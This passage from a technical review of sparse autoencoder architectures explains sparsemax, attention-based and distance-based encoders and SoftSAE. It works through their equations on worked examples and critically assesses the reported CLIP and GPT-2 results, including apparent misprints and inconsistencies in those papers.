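| SoftSAE | 302 | 92.0% | 0.029 | 0.178 | 0.250 |

BatchTopK explained more of the variance than SoftSAE at all five targets, with a similar number of latents. If directions do not overlap, keeping the highest scores in the batch already gives the lowest possible total error for a given number of activations, so a predictor could at best match that allocation.

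The case for SoftSAE therefore depends on the quality of its latents. It had less absorption than BatchTopK at every target, and less than TopK at every target except the lowest, 20. Matryoshka had far less than any of them up to a target of 160, but more at 320, where SoftSAE had the least. SoftSAE also had the highest score for targeted probe perturbation at 320, but the lowest at 80. Because that measure is noisy, the absorption results are better evidence. They don't show that a varying K reduces absorption, because soft selection also changes how the latents learn and the paper does not test SoftSAE with a constant K.

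SoftSAE took about 6 hours to train on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 2.5 for the other designs, mostly because of its soft top-k operator. A faster version of the operator may remove much of this slowdown. *Fast LapSum* (Antczak, Książek and colleagues, 2026) replaces the repeated search for the threshold with a sort and a single scan. On a batch of 16 inputs with 4,096 scores each, the size of SoftSAE's CLIP dictionary, the scan made the operator 11.8 times faster. Changes to how the GPU runs the calculation brought the total speedup to 72.6 times. The paper mentions TopK autoencoders as a possible use but does not train any. The predictor would still add some computation, because its hidden layer is as wide as the dictionary and so has as many weights as the encoder.

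### What the learned K measures

On images, SoftSAE's K often matches how complex the image would look to a person. The images with the lowest K mostly show a single object on a plain background, and those with the highest K show several objects or written text. But these are selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how closely K follows the number of objects.

They also simplified some of the complex images to see whether K would fall. Covering parts with black rectangles lowered it, but blurring those parts or filling them in to match the background lowered it more. They suggest that the predictor partly treats the rectangles' sharp edges as information. CLIP may well represent edges, but a person counting the concepts in a picture would not include them.

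Many of the images with the lowest K showed birds. Stępień and colleagues think this is because a few latents are enough to capture a bird in CLIP. If so, K depends on the dictionary as well as the image, because an equally simple picture of something the dictionary represents poorly would need more latents. Absorption can lower the count. For example, when a latent for "short" also represents "starts with S", one active latent stands for two concepts.

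None of the papers on these three designs reports a direct test of whether the predicted K rises and falls with the number of concepts in each input. Such a test needs inputs with a known number of concepts, so researchers could run it on artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know the average number of concepts per input, which they call the "true L0", only for such data.

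## Sparsemax and attention-based encoders

Sparsemax leaves two latents active on input A and four on input B, the counts that a design that predicts K should choose, but it needs no predictor. It makes the activations on each input sum to exactly one and sets latents whose scores are too low to zero. Two sparse autoencoders use it. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds it into an attention layer, and SpaDE (Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) applies it to distances.

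### A projection onto weights that sum to one

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced the function as an alternative to softmax, the usual way to turn scores into weights that sum to one:

$$\text{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Powers of $e$ are always positive, so softmax gives every latent some weight. On A it gives (0.37, 0.28, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08), with all five latents active. Sparsemax instead returns the vector closest to the scores among all those whose entries are non-negative and sum to one:

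$$\text{sparsemax}(s) = \underset{z \ge 0,\ \sum_i z_i = 1}{\arg\min}\ \|z - s\|^2$$

Sparsemax is the same kind of projection as ReLU, with the extra condition that the weights sum to one. The set of allowed weights is called the simplex, and with three latents it is a triangle. At a corner, all the weight is on one latent; on an edge, it is divided between two; and inside the triangle, it is divided among all three. For many score vectors, the nearest point of the triangle is on an edge or at a corner, so at least one latent gets a weight of exactly zero.

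### Finding the threshold

At the nearest point, every active latent's value must be the same amount below its score. Suppose latent 1's value were 0.6 below its score and latent 2's only 0.5 below. Moving a little weight from latent 2 to latent 1 would then reduce the squared distance without changing the total. Calling the common amount τ gives

$$z_i = \max(s_i - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $k$ latents are active, their values must sum to one, so

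$$\tau = \frac{\left(\sum_{\text{active}} s_i\right) - 1}{k}$$

To find $k$, sort the scores from highest to lowest, $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and take the largest $k$ for which

$$1 + k\,s_{(k)} > \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{(j)}$$

Rearranging this makes it easier to interpret:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(s_{(j)} - s_{(k)}\right) < 1$$

Under sparsemax, a latent is active if the amounts by which higher scores exceed its own add up to less than 1. On A, latent 1 scores 0.3 more than latent 2, so latent 2 is active. Latents 1 and 2 score 0.9 and 0.6 more than latent 3, which adds up to 1.5, so latent 3 is inactive.

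| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, scores | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| A, total lead of higher scores | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| A, after sparsemax (τ = 0.55) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, scores | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.4 |
| B, total lead of higher scores | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| B, after sparsemax (τ = 0.175) | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0 |

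Subtracting τ is soft thresholding, as with an L1 penalty, except that sparsemax calculates a new τ for each input. Latent 3 is active on B with a score of 0.4, but on A it would stay off even with a score of 0.5. JumpReLU can't do this because each latent's threshold is the same for all inputs. Similarly, Wang and colleagues call their design a more precise version of BatchTopK because BatchTopK applies one cutoff to a whole batch.

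### Training without jumps

With TopK or JumpReLU, a latent that switches on jumps from zero to its full score, whereas with sparsemax its value rises gradually from zero. For example, if latent 3's score on A rose from 0.3 to just above 0.55, its sparsemax value would be just above zero.

As long as the same latents stay active, the output is a linear function of the scores. Raising one active score by 0.01 adds 0.01 to that latent's value but also raises τ by 0.01/$k$, which lowers every active value by that amount. On A, the latent gains 0.005 and the other active latent loses 0.005. On B, it gains 0.0075 and the other three lose 0.0025 each. The reconstruction error can therefore train the encoder directly, without a straight-through estimator or SoftSAE's soft weights.

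Wang and colleagues describe sparsemax as differentiable everywhere. Martins and Astudillo exclude the points where the set of active latents changes, because the slope changes abruptly there. These abrupt changes do little harm in practice, and ReLU has the same kind of kink at zero.

The gradient for an inactive latent is zero, as it is with TopK, so sparsemax does not by itself prevent dead latents. The zero gradients also reduce the compute needed to train large dictionaries, because the backward pass only has to process the active latents.

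### An autoencoder built from attention

Language models use attention to move information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a query from the token's activation vector and compares it with a key from each token. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that key's token's value vector gets in the output. In cross-attention, the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another.

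In Wang and colleagues' autoencoder, the query comes from the input and the keys and values come from the dictionary. The dictionary consists of $M$ learned vectors $c_i$, each with as many numbers as the input. Three learned square matrices turn the input and the dictionary vectors into queries, keys and values:

$$q = W_Q\,x, \qquad k_i = W_K\,c_i, \qquad v_i = W_V\,c_i$$

Each latent's score is the dot product of the query with its key, divided by the square root of the input's dimension $d$, as is standard in attention:

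$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Sparsemax replaces the usual softmax, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$z = \text{sparsemax}(s), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i z_i\,v_i$$

The training loss is the squared error alone. There is no K to choose and no sparsity penalty to weight.

This is closer to an ordinary sparse autoencoder than the attention terms suggest. Substituting the query and key into the formula for the score gives

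$$s_i = x \cdot \frac{W_Q^{\top} W_K\,c_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Each latent's score is thus the dot product of the input with a fixed vector, which is like a row of an ordinary encoder matrix. After training, one could compute these vectors once, store the value vectors as decoder columns, and discard the queries and keys. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only as a product, so a single matrix could represent the same functions, though it might train differently.

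Apart from sparsemax, the main difference is that the encoder and decoder share the vectors $c_i$. If $W_V$ is invertible, each latent's encoder direction is its decoder direction multiplied by a matrix that is the same for all latents. An ordinary autoencoder learns the two directions separately. Sharing also nearly halves a large dictionary's parameter count. With 49,152 latents and 768 dimensions, the size used for CLIP, the attention version has about 39.5 million parameters, compared with about 75.5 million for an ordinary one.

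Wang and colleagues argue that sharing the vectors makes the learned concepts more coherent. In their ablation on image classification, however, replacing ReLU with sparsemax helped far more than sharing them did.

The shared matrices may also affect dead latents. An inactive latent's $c_i$ gets no gradient, but $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keep changing as other latents train, so the latent's score still moves. This could revive a dead latent, although nothing in the loss pushes its score upwards.

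### Missing offsets

The equations have no counterpart to the ordinary autoencoder's offsets, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$. The output does not need one, because the dictionary can absorb any constant offset that $W_V$ can produce. Adding the same vector $a$ to every $c_i$ shifts every value vector by $W_V\,a$, and the output shifts by $W_V\,a$ too because the weights sum to one. It also changes every score by the same amount, but the sparsemax weights stay the same because τ changes by that amount too.

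The encoder's bias, which helps suppress interference, is harder to replace. The attention version can reproduce its effect only through whatever component its inputs share.

### The scale of the scores

Sparsemax's output depends only on the differences between scores, so their signs don't matter. Subtracting 10 from all of A's scores would make them all negative, but the output would still be (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0, 0). So at least one latent is always active, even on an input that matches nothing in the dictionary.

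Multiplying the scores does change the output. It multiplies the leads in the table above, but the limit stays at one:

| Scores multiplied by | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents on A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents on B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues say that τ measures how complex the input's content is, because an input with several concepts tends to have many similar scores. The table partly supports this, since B has at least as many active latents as A at every scale. But changing only the scale can reduce B's count from five to one. At the lowest scale, B activates latent 5, despite its negative score.

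In the attention autoencoder, the scale depends partly on $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Training can adjust these matrices to make the code sparser or denser, so the average count is learned instead of chosen. The loss doesn't favour a small count, so the autoencoder ends up sparse only if averaging a few value vectors reconstructs the inputs better than averaging many.

The length of the input vector also affects how many latents are active. With no encoder offset, making A's vector four times as long without changing its direction would multiply its scores by four. The number of active latents would then fall from two to one, although the concepts would still be present in the same proportions. Normalising all inputs to the same length would prevent this, but the paper mentions no such step.

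The division by $\sqrt{d}$ matters for the same reason. Wang and colleagues include it in the equation for the architecture but leave it out when they define the scores for sparsemax. With 768 dimensions, it lowers the scores by a factor of about 28. If the undivided scores of 49,152 latents were independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then by a rough calculation sparsemax would leave about 4 latents active without the division and 95 with it. Training can compensate by rescaling the matrices, so the difference matters most at the start.

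Sparsemax turns both (0, 1) and (100, 101) into (0, 1). In *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018) think the second pair should get nearly equal weights, because its scores are almost the same relative to their size. A function that ignores scale would do this, but they note that any such function is undefined when all the scores are zero and can change arbitrarily fast nearby. They propose an adjustable compromise. They also show that multiplying the scores by a constant gives direct control over sparsity. In an autoencoder, setting that constant by hand would control the average number of active features much as K does.

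### An average instead of a sum

Sparsemax weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the attention autoencoder's output is a weighted average of its value vectors, and its norm cannot exceed the largest norm among those vectors.

This makes it harder to represent how strongly a concept is present. Suppose two inputs contain only the same concept, at strengths 1 and 3. An ordinary latent would have activation values of 1 and 3. But if only one sparsemax latent is active, its weight is 1 both times, and the two reconstructions are identical. To reconstruct the inputs differently, the autoencoder must mix in another latent. It could have one value vector of length 3 in the concept's direction and another of length zero. A weight of 1/3 on the longer vector would then reconstruct the weaker input.

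Hindupur and colleagues prove that this trick always works in principle for data built from ordinary sparse sums. It divides the data by the largest total activation of any input and adds an all-zero entry to the dictionary to take up the remaining weight. If the positive scores of A and B are their true activations, the totals are 2.5 and 1.7. Dividing by 2.5 gives A weights of (0.48, 0.36, 0.12, 0.04), which sum to one, and B weights of (0.2, 0.18, 0.16, 0.14), with the remaining 0.32 on the zero entry.

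Requiring the weights to sum to one does not limit what a dictionary can represent, apart from the overall scale. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and a single-layer encoder may not be able to compute them. The zero entry would also add one to L0 on many inputs without representing a concept.

Activation values also become harder to interpret, because each one depends on the other latents. If latent 1's score on A fell from 1.2 to 0, the output would change from (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). Latent 2's value would more than double and latent 3 would switch on, although neither latent's score had changed. The values are also not proportional to the scores. Latent 1's score on A is 1.33 times latent 2's, but subtracting τ makes its value 1.86 times as high.

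### SpaDE and distances to prototypes

Wang and colleagues describe a higher score as meaning that the query and the concept are closer together. This is only reliable if all the keys have the same length, because a dot product also grows with the length of the key. For the query (1, 0), a key at (1, 0) has a dot product of 1, while a key at (3, 1), which is further away, has one of 3.

SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, uses distance itself. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, a learned point in the same space as the inputs, and the activation values are

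$$z = \text{sparsemax}(s), \qquad s_i = -\lambda\,\|x - w_i\|^2$$

Here λ is a learned positive scale, not a penalty weight. The nearest prototype has the highest score. A separate decoder matrix starts equal to the prototypes and then trains freely.

Squared distance looks like a large departure from a linear encoder. Expanding the square shows that it is a small one:

$$-\lambda\,\|x - w_i\|^2 = -\lambda\,\|x\|^2 + 2\lambda\,w_i \cdot x - \lambda\,\|w_i\|^2$$

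The first term is the same for every latent, so it does not affect sparsemax's output. The remaining terms are a linear score, $2\lambda\,w_i \cdot x$, and an offset, $-\lambda\|w_i\|^2$, for each latent. The offset cancels the advantage a long prototype would otherwise have.

Suppose λ = 1 and two prototypes lie on the same line from the origin, at distances 1 and 3. Inputs on that line then get these weights:

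| Input's position | Squared distances | Linear scores with offset | SpaDE weights | Weights without offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 4 | 1 and −3 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | 4 and 0 | 5 and 9 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The offset makes each prototype respond to the inputs near it, so two latents can represent concepts that share a direction but differ in magnitude. Without the offset, the longer prototype gets all the weight at every position. In one experiment by Hindupur and colleagues, SpaDE also isolated a concept that no straight boundary could separate from the others, while ReLU and JumpReLU failed to.

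The expansion also means that a linear encoder with a freely learned offset for each latent, followed by sparsemax, could produce exactly the same activation values as SpaDE's distance-based encoder. SpaDE restricts that linear encoder by fixing each offset to the value that makes a latent respond to nearby inputs. This restriction could help if concepts form compact clusters, but could hurt if they don't.

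The scale λ affects sparsity as it does in the attention autoencoder. At λ = 0.1, the input at position 1 would have scores of 0 and −0.4, so both latents would be active, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Hindupur and colleagues start λ at $1/(2d)$ and train it with the other parameters.

Unlike the attention autoencoder, SpaDE also has a sparsity term in its loss. An ordinary L1 penalty would be useless here, because the activation values always sum to one and the penalty would never change. SpaDE weights each value by the squared distance to its prototype instead:

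$$\sum_i z_i\,\|x - w_i\|^2$$

This penalty discourages the use of distant prototypes and pulls active ones towards the data. Researchers still have to choose its strength relative to the reconstruction error.

### The entmax family

Softmax and sparsemax belong to the same family of functions, which Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, named entmax. A parameter α selects the member of the family. Softmax has α = 1 and sparsemax has α = 2. For any α above 1, the weights are

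$$z_i = \max\big((\alpha - 1)\,s_i - \tau,\ 0\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

where τ is again whatever makes them sum to one. All these members can give exact zeros, and higher values of α tend to give more of them. With α = 1.5, A becomes about (0.54, 0.34, 0.08, 0.03, 0), so four latents are active instead of two. On B all five are active, although latent 5 has a weight of only 0.007.

Each member of the family maximises the weighted average of the scores plus a bonus for spreading the weight. For sparsemax, the quantity is

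$$\sum_i z_i\,s_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i z_i\,(1 - z_i)$$

The bonus is zero when one latent has all the weight. On A, putting all the weight on latent 1 gives a total of 1.2, while sparsemax's weights of 0.65 and 0.35 give an average score of 1.095 and a bonus of about 0.23, for a total of 1.32. A larger scale leaves fewer latents active because it increases the scores but not the bonus. Multiplying the scores by 4 raises the total to 4.8 for latent 1 alone, but only to 4.61 for the weights of 0.65 and 0.35.

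The parameter α also determines how far the top score must exceed the others to receive all the weight. The required lead is 1/(α − 1), which is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for α = 1.5. Softmax never gives the top score all the weight, however large its lead.

Peters and colleagues point out that values of α other than 2 may give slopes that are more informative for training. The slopes of sparsemax (α = 2) depend only on which latents are active, so they are the same at weights of (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). With other values of α, the slopes also depend on the weights. Computing the weights is harder in general, but Peters and colleagues found an exact algorithm for α = 1.5 that runs nearly as fast as softmax on a GPU.

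Language-model researchers have also made the sparsity of entmax attention learnable. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019), each attention head, one of several attention units working in parallel, can learn its own α. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues learn the scale of the scores instead in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025). They note that the gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ random scores grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log n}$, so a scale that suits a short text makes attention too narrow on a long one. Their method multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the text's length and content, and the heads learned quite different factors.

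For a sparse autoencoder, $n$ is the number of latents. Increasing it from 3,072 to 24,576, the range Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2, would widen the gap by about 12%. This change is small, and the autoencoder's matrices can adjust to it because the dictionary does not grow after training. A content-dependent factor could be more useful, because it could learn to offset the effect of the input's length on the number of active latents.

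## What the experiments on the sparsemax attention autoencoder found

Wang and colleagues tested their autoencoder, which uses sparsemax inside an attention layer, on one image model and one language model. The image model was CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder, which divides each image into 196 patches and adds a summary token for the whole image. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 latents on its activations for ImageNet images. For the language model, GPT-2 small, they used dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 latents and a billion tokens of web text.

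The experiments compared the sparsemax attention autoencoder with five other designs. TopK and BatchTopK used K = 32, and ReLU, JumpReLU and Gated used a sparsity penalty with a weight of 0.001.

### Classifying images from a few latents

The main image test measures how well CLIP still recognises objects when only a few latents remain. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for a ReLU autoencoder. For each class, such as a breed of dog, evaluators find the latents that fire most often on training images of that class. They keep the top 1, 5, 10 or 50, set the rest to zero and put the reconstruction back into CLIP. CLIP then compares the image vector with its text vectors for all the class names and picks the closest.

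These are the accuracies on ImageNet, where CLIP scores 67.3% with its own activations:

| Latents kept | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.1% | 15.8% | 22.2% | 34.9% | 63.7% |
| JumpReLU | 3.5% | 17.6% | 35.0% | 40.9% | 63.0% |
| Gated | 5.6% | 12.9% | 35.5% | 50.2% | 62.5% |
| TopK | 3.4% | 8.3% | 32.6% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| BatchTopK | 1.6% | 15.6% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 61.1% |
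| Sparsemax attention | 10.9% | 33.5% | 42.1% | 59.9% | 65.1% |

With one latent, sparsemax gets 10.9% accuracy, while the others get between 1.6% and 5.6%. Its lead is much smaller with 50 latents, and with all of them it is 1.4 points ahead of ReLU. ReLU's result is close to what Lim and colleagues found with their autoencoder, which lowered CLIP's accuracy from 68.3% to 64.8%.

The same pattern holds across all 11 image sets tested. On average, sparsemax scores 17.7% with one latent, about twice the 8.9% of ReLU, the next best design. With 50 latents, sparsemax scores 45.8% and BatchTopK 44.6%. With all latents, sparsemax leads ReLU by 49.7% to 47.5%, but nearly half of that gap comes from one set of drawings, ImageNet-Sketch.

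Sparsemax came first in 49 of the 55 combinations of image set and number of latents. The exceptions were:

| Image set | Latents kept | Sparsemax attention | Best other design |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 34.1% | 39.8% (Gated) |
| EuroSAT | All | 32.4% | 34.6% (Gated) |
| Oxford Pets | 1 | 25.2% | 27.0% (JumpReLU) |
| Oxford Pets | 50 | 77.4% | 79.6% (TopK) |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 50 | 57.0% | 57.2% (BatchTopK) |
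| FGVC Aircraft | All | 19.5% | 19.8% (ReLU) |

Each accuracy is an average of three runs. Wang and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so the smallest gaps may be noise.

### How far to trust the image test

CLIP sometimes scores higher with the autoencoders' latents than with its own activations. On DTD, a dataset of textures, it scores 44.8% with its own activations and 50.2% with 50 sparsemax latents. On EuroSAT, the scores are 38.6% and 47.8%. Wang and colleagues think the autoencoder removes noise and keeps the patterns that identify the object.

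A simpler possible explanation is that the correct label helped to choose the latents kept for each test image, since they appear to be those of the image's own class. This would also explain why accuracy on these two sets falls again when all the latents are switched back on. Every design gets the same help, so the ranking of the designs may still be informative, but the accuracies don't show how well the latents would identify an unlabelled image.

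Choosing latents by how often they fire may also favour sparsemax. A latent that fires on almost everything would rank high for every class without helping to tell the classes apart. Lim and colleagues found that keeping or removing the latents most common across a whole dataset changed accuracy little until they kept or removed many of them. A design with many latents that fire on almost everything would therefore do badly when only one or five latents are kept, even if it also had good latents for each class.

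The cutoff for "firing" could matter too. Lim and colleagues count a latent as active on a patch only if its value is above 0.2. Sparsemax values sum to one, so at most four latents per patch can pass. If Wang and colleagues kept this cutoff, only the strongest sparsemax latents would have entered their ranking, while many more latents per patch could have qualified under the other designs.

One of the baselines also looks wrong. On Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects, unmodified CLIP scores 32.4% in the Wang results, while Lim and colleagues got about 93% from the same kind of CLIP model. They tested each half of the classes separately, which is easier, but that can hardly explain a 60-point gap.

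### Sparsemax and attention tested separately

The design changes two things at once, the activation function and the encoder. To separate them, Wang and colleagues also trained an attention autoencoder with ReLU and an ordinary autoencoder with sparsemax. On ImageNet, they found:

| Latents kept | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder, ReLU | 3.1% | 15.8% | 22.2% | 34.9% | 63.7% |
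| Attention, ReLU | 3.9% | 16.9% | 24.1% | 36.3% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary encoder, sparsemax | 7.9% | 29.9% | 39.7% | 55.3% | 64.7% |
| Attention, sparsemax | 10.9% | 33.5% | 42.1% | 59.9% | 65.1% |

Most of the gain comes from sparsemax. With ten latents, sparsemax alone adds 17.6 points, attention alone adds 1.9, and the two together add 20. Attention helps more with sparsemax than with ReLU, adding 4.6 points compared with 1.5 at 50 latents.

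This is the best evidence in the paper that the activation function matters, because the two ordinary autoencoders should differ in little else. But the baseline is ReLU with an L1 penalty, the weakest design in most recent comparisons. With 50 latents, sparsemax on an ordinary encoder gets 55.3%, below the stronger TopK (56.1%) and BatchTopK (58.5%) designs, so the full design's lead at that size depends on attention. The experiment did not test TopK with attention, so it is unknown whether attention would help TopK as much.

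### Reusing the average count as K

On ImageNet, the trained sparsemax autoencoder used 24 latents per input on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that this number could serve as K in other designs, which would replace the usual trial and error. They retrained TopK and BatchTopK with K = 24 and tested them on Food101, a set of pictures of 101 dishes:

| Latents kept | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
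| TopK, K = 32 | 8.6% | 21.7% | 30.2% | 57.9% | 55.0% |
| TopK, K = 24 | 1.0% | 24.4% | 42.9% | 66.8% | 47.7% |
| BatchTopK, K = 32 | 6.5% | 37.9% | 49.0% | 68.4% | 75.4% |
| BatchTopK, K = 24 | 7.4% | 44.5% | 49.5% | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| Sparsemax attention | 26.1% | 51.7% | 59.2% | 69.5% | 80.0% |

BatchTopK improves at every setting, though by about a percentage point or less at four of the five. TopK improves with 5, 10 and 50 latents but gets worse with one and with all. With one latent, its accuracy falls to 1.0%, which is what random guessing among 101 dishes would give.

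Testing two values of K on one image set is not enough to show that 24 is a good choice. If accuracy in this test keeps rising as K falls, 16 might have done better than 24. Finding out would require testing several values on either side of 24.

This experiment is the paper's closest comparison at equal L0, since BatchTopK with K = 24 and sparsemax should use about the same number of latents on average. Sparsemax keeps a large lead with one latent and a 4.4-point lead with all of them, but the two are level with 50. Fewer active latents therefore can't explain all of sparsemax's advantage on Food101, unless its average there is very different from 24.

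### Error and loss on text

For GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured only reconstruction. These are the normalised squared errors on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages they trained on:

| Latents in the dictionary | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| JumpReLU | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Gated | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.489 |
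| TopK | 0.014 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| BatchTopK | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Sparsemax attention | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

Sparsemax has the lowest error at every size. The same is true on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, where its errors are 0.008, 0.046, 0.007 and 0.045.

However, the errors rise and fall as the dictionary grows. Doubling it from 3,072 to 6,144 latents makes sparsemax's error almost eight times as large, the next doubling brings it back down, and the one after that raises it again. TopK's error follows the same pattern. A larger dictionary can represent everything a smaller one can, so its error should normally be lower or about the same. Wang and colleagues don't explain the jumps, but because they occur at the same sizes for both activation functions, the cause is probably something in the training or evaluation of those runs.

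The jumps are also larger than most of the differences between designs. Sparsemax with 24,576 latents has nearly three times the error of TopK with 3,072.

BatchTopK's reported error of 0.060 on OpenWebText with 12,288 latents may be a misprint. At that size, BatchTopK and TopK have the same error on WikiText-103 (0.018), and their effects on GPT-2's predictions are almost identical on OpenWebText. If the true value is about 0.010, sparsemax's lead over BatchTopK there is much smaller than reported.

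The second table gives the change in GPT-2's prediction loss on OpenWebText with the reconstruction in place:

| Latents in the dictionary | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −4.709 | −4.656 | −4.614 | −1.562 |
| JumpReLU | −0.586 | −1.300 | −0.928 | −1.151 |
| Gated | −1.738 | −1.422 | −2.679 | −1.309 |
| TopK | 0.209 | −1.778 | 0.306 | −1.261 |
| BatchTopK | 0.196 | −1.742 | 0.302 | −1.740 |
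| Sparsemax attention | 0.031 | −1.516 | 0.012 | −0.395 |

Negative numbers must mean that GPT-2's predictions got worse. ReLU's −4.7 can't be a drop in loss, because GPT-2's loss starts below 4.7 and can't fall below zero. Positive numbers would then mean that GPT-2 predicted text better from an imperfect copy of its activations than from the activations themselves, which is hard to believe for a gain as large as TopK's 0.306.

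If values closer to zero are better, sparsemax is best at three of the four sizes, but JumpReLU and Gated do less damage at 6,144 latents. Sparsemax's result at that size is also poor in absolute terms, because a loss increase of 1.516 makes GPT-2's perplexity 4.6 times as high. On WikiText-103, where all the values are negative, sparsemax does the least damage at every size, with values from −0.106 at 3,072 latents to −2.234 at 6,144.

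The main gap in the text results is the missing count of active latents for sparsemax. TopK used 32. The sparsemax training loss does not favour a small count, so sparsemax could have used far more than 32 latents on text and reconstructed better for that reason alone. It averaged 24 on ImageNet, but with a different model and a different kind of input, so the count on text could be different.

The errors don't help to estimate the number of active latents. Lee and colleagues' TopK autoencoder, trained on a different layer of GPT-2 small, needed 512 active latents to reach an error of 0.009 with a dictionary of 12,288. Here TopK reaches 0.010 with 32 active latents and the same dictionary size. The two papers probably normalise the error differently, so sparsemax's error of 0.004 may not mean that it explains 99.6% of the variance.

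### Monosemanticity and sparsity

In their supplement, Wang and colleagues report further measures for four of the CLIP autoencoders:

| | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Sparsemax attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average monosemanticity score | 0.163 | 0.055 | 0.124 | 0.348 |
| Highest monosemanticity score | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.903 | 0.958 |
| Variance left unexplained | 9.8% | 16.9% | 27.8% | 12.9% |
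| Cosine similarity to the input | 0.953 | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.934 |
| Agreement on nearest neighbours | 0.812 | 0.701 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| Share of activation values that are zero | 92.8% | 96.6% | 81.4% | 97.9% |

The strongest sign that sparsemax gives cleaner latents is its average monosemanticity score, which is more than twice ReLU's. But ReLU reconstructs the input better and is slightly ahead on the fifth row, which measures whether inputs that are close together in CLIP's space stay close when described by their latents.

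A higher monosemanticity score can come from greater sparsity alone. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, lowering K generally raised the score but made reconstruction much worse, with variance explained falling from 74.9% at K = 50 to 31.3% at K = 1. Sparsity can't fully explain the scores in the sparsemax attention experiments, because TopK has more zeros than ReLU but a much lower score. Dead latents could also lower an average score, depending on how they are counted.

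In the same paper's user study, people agreed with the scores only 55.7% of the time when two latents' scores differed by less than 0.1, which is little better than guessing. Agreement rose steadily as the gap grew. Sparsemax's average lead over ReLU is 0.19, so the improvement may not be obvious to someone comparing individual latents.

The reported sparsity figures do not fit the rest of the paper. With K = 32 and 49,152 latents, 99.93% of TopK's values should be zero, but the reported figure is 96.6%, which would mean about 1,670 active latents. Sparsemax's 97.9% would mean about 1,030 active latents, not 24. If the figures count every latent active anywhere in an image, TopK's is possible, since 197 tokens with 32 latents each could use up to 6,304 different latents. But BatchTopK's figure corresponds to about 9,140 latents, above that limit.

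*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), which uses the same set of measures, has a similar discrepancy. It reports 95.0% zeros for a TopK autoencoder with K = 64 and 6,144 latents, where 99.0% would be expected. Counting across patches can't be the reason there, because the paper uses a single vector per image. Both papers' evaluations may count scores that TopK should have removed, but that would not explain the sparsemax figure.

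The results on dead latents contain another mix-up. Wang and colleagues say the column labelled "DO" measures dead concepts, and report 0.001 for sparsemax and 0.003 for ReLU and TopK. In Zaigrajew and colleagues, the same label stands for decoder orthogonality, the average cosine similarity between dictionary directions, and the values are of similar size. The column therefore doesn't clearly support the claim that sparsemax avoids the dead latents of TopK.

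### Failure cases

Wang and colleagues also looked at the three strongest latents on individual images. For a picture of a swimming pool, sparsemax had separate latents for the pool, the building and the trees. BatchTopK sometimes produced two latents with nearly the same example images, or a single latent that mixed wheat with bread. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either design has such problems.

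Sparsemax had similar problems in the failure cases that the researchers chose to show:

- On a photo of the footballer Lionel Messi, two latents stood for football and the crowd, but the third grouped together short sleeves and similar colours.
- On a photo of a child eating an apple, the three latents stood for "baby", "cute girl" and "playing girl", and none of them represented the apple.
- On a photo of a football match, the football latent also responded to pictures that had nothing to do with football.

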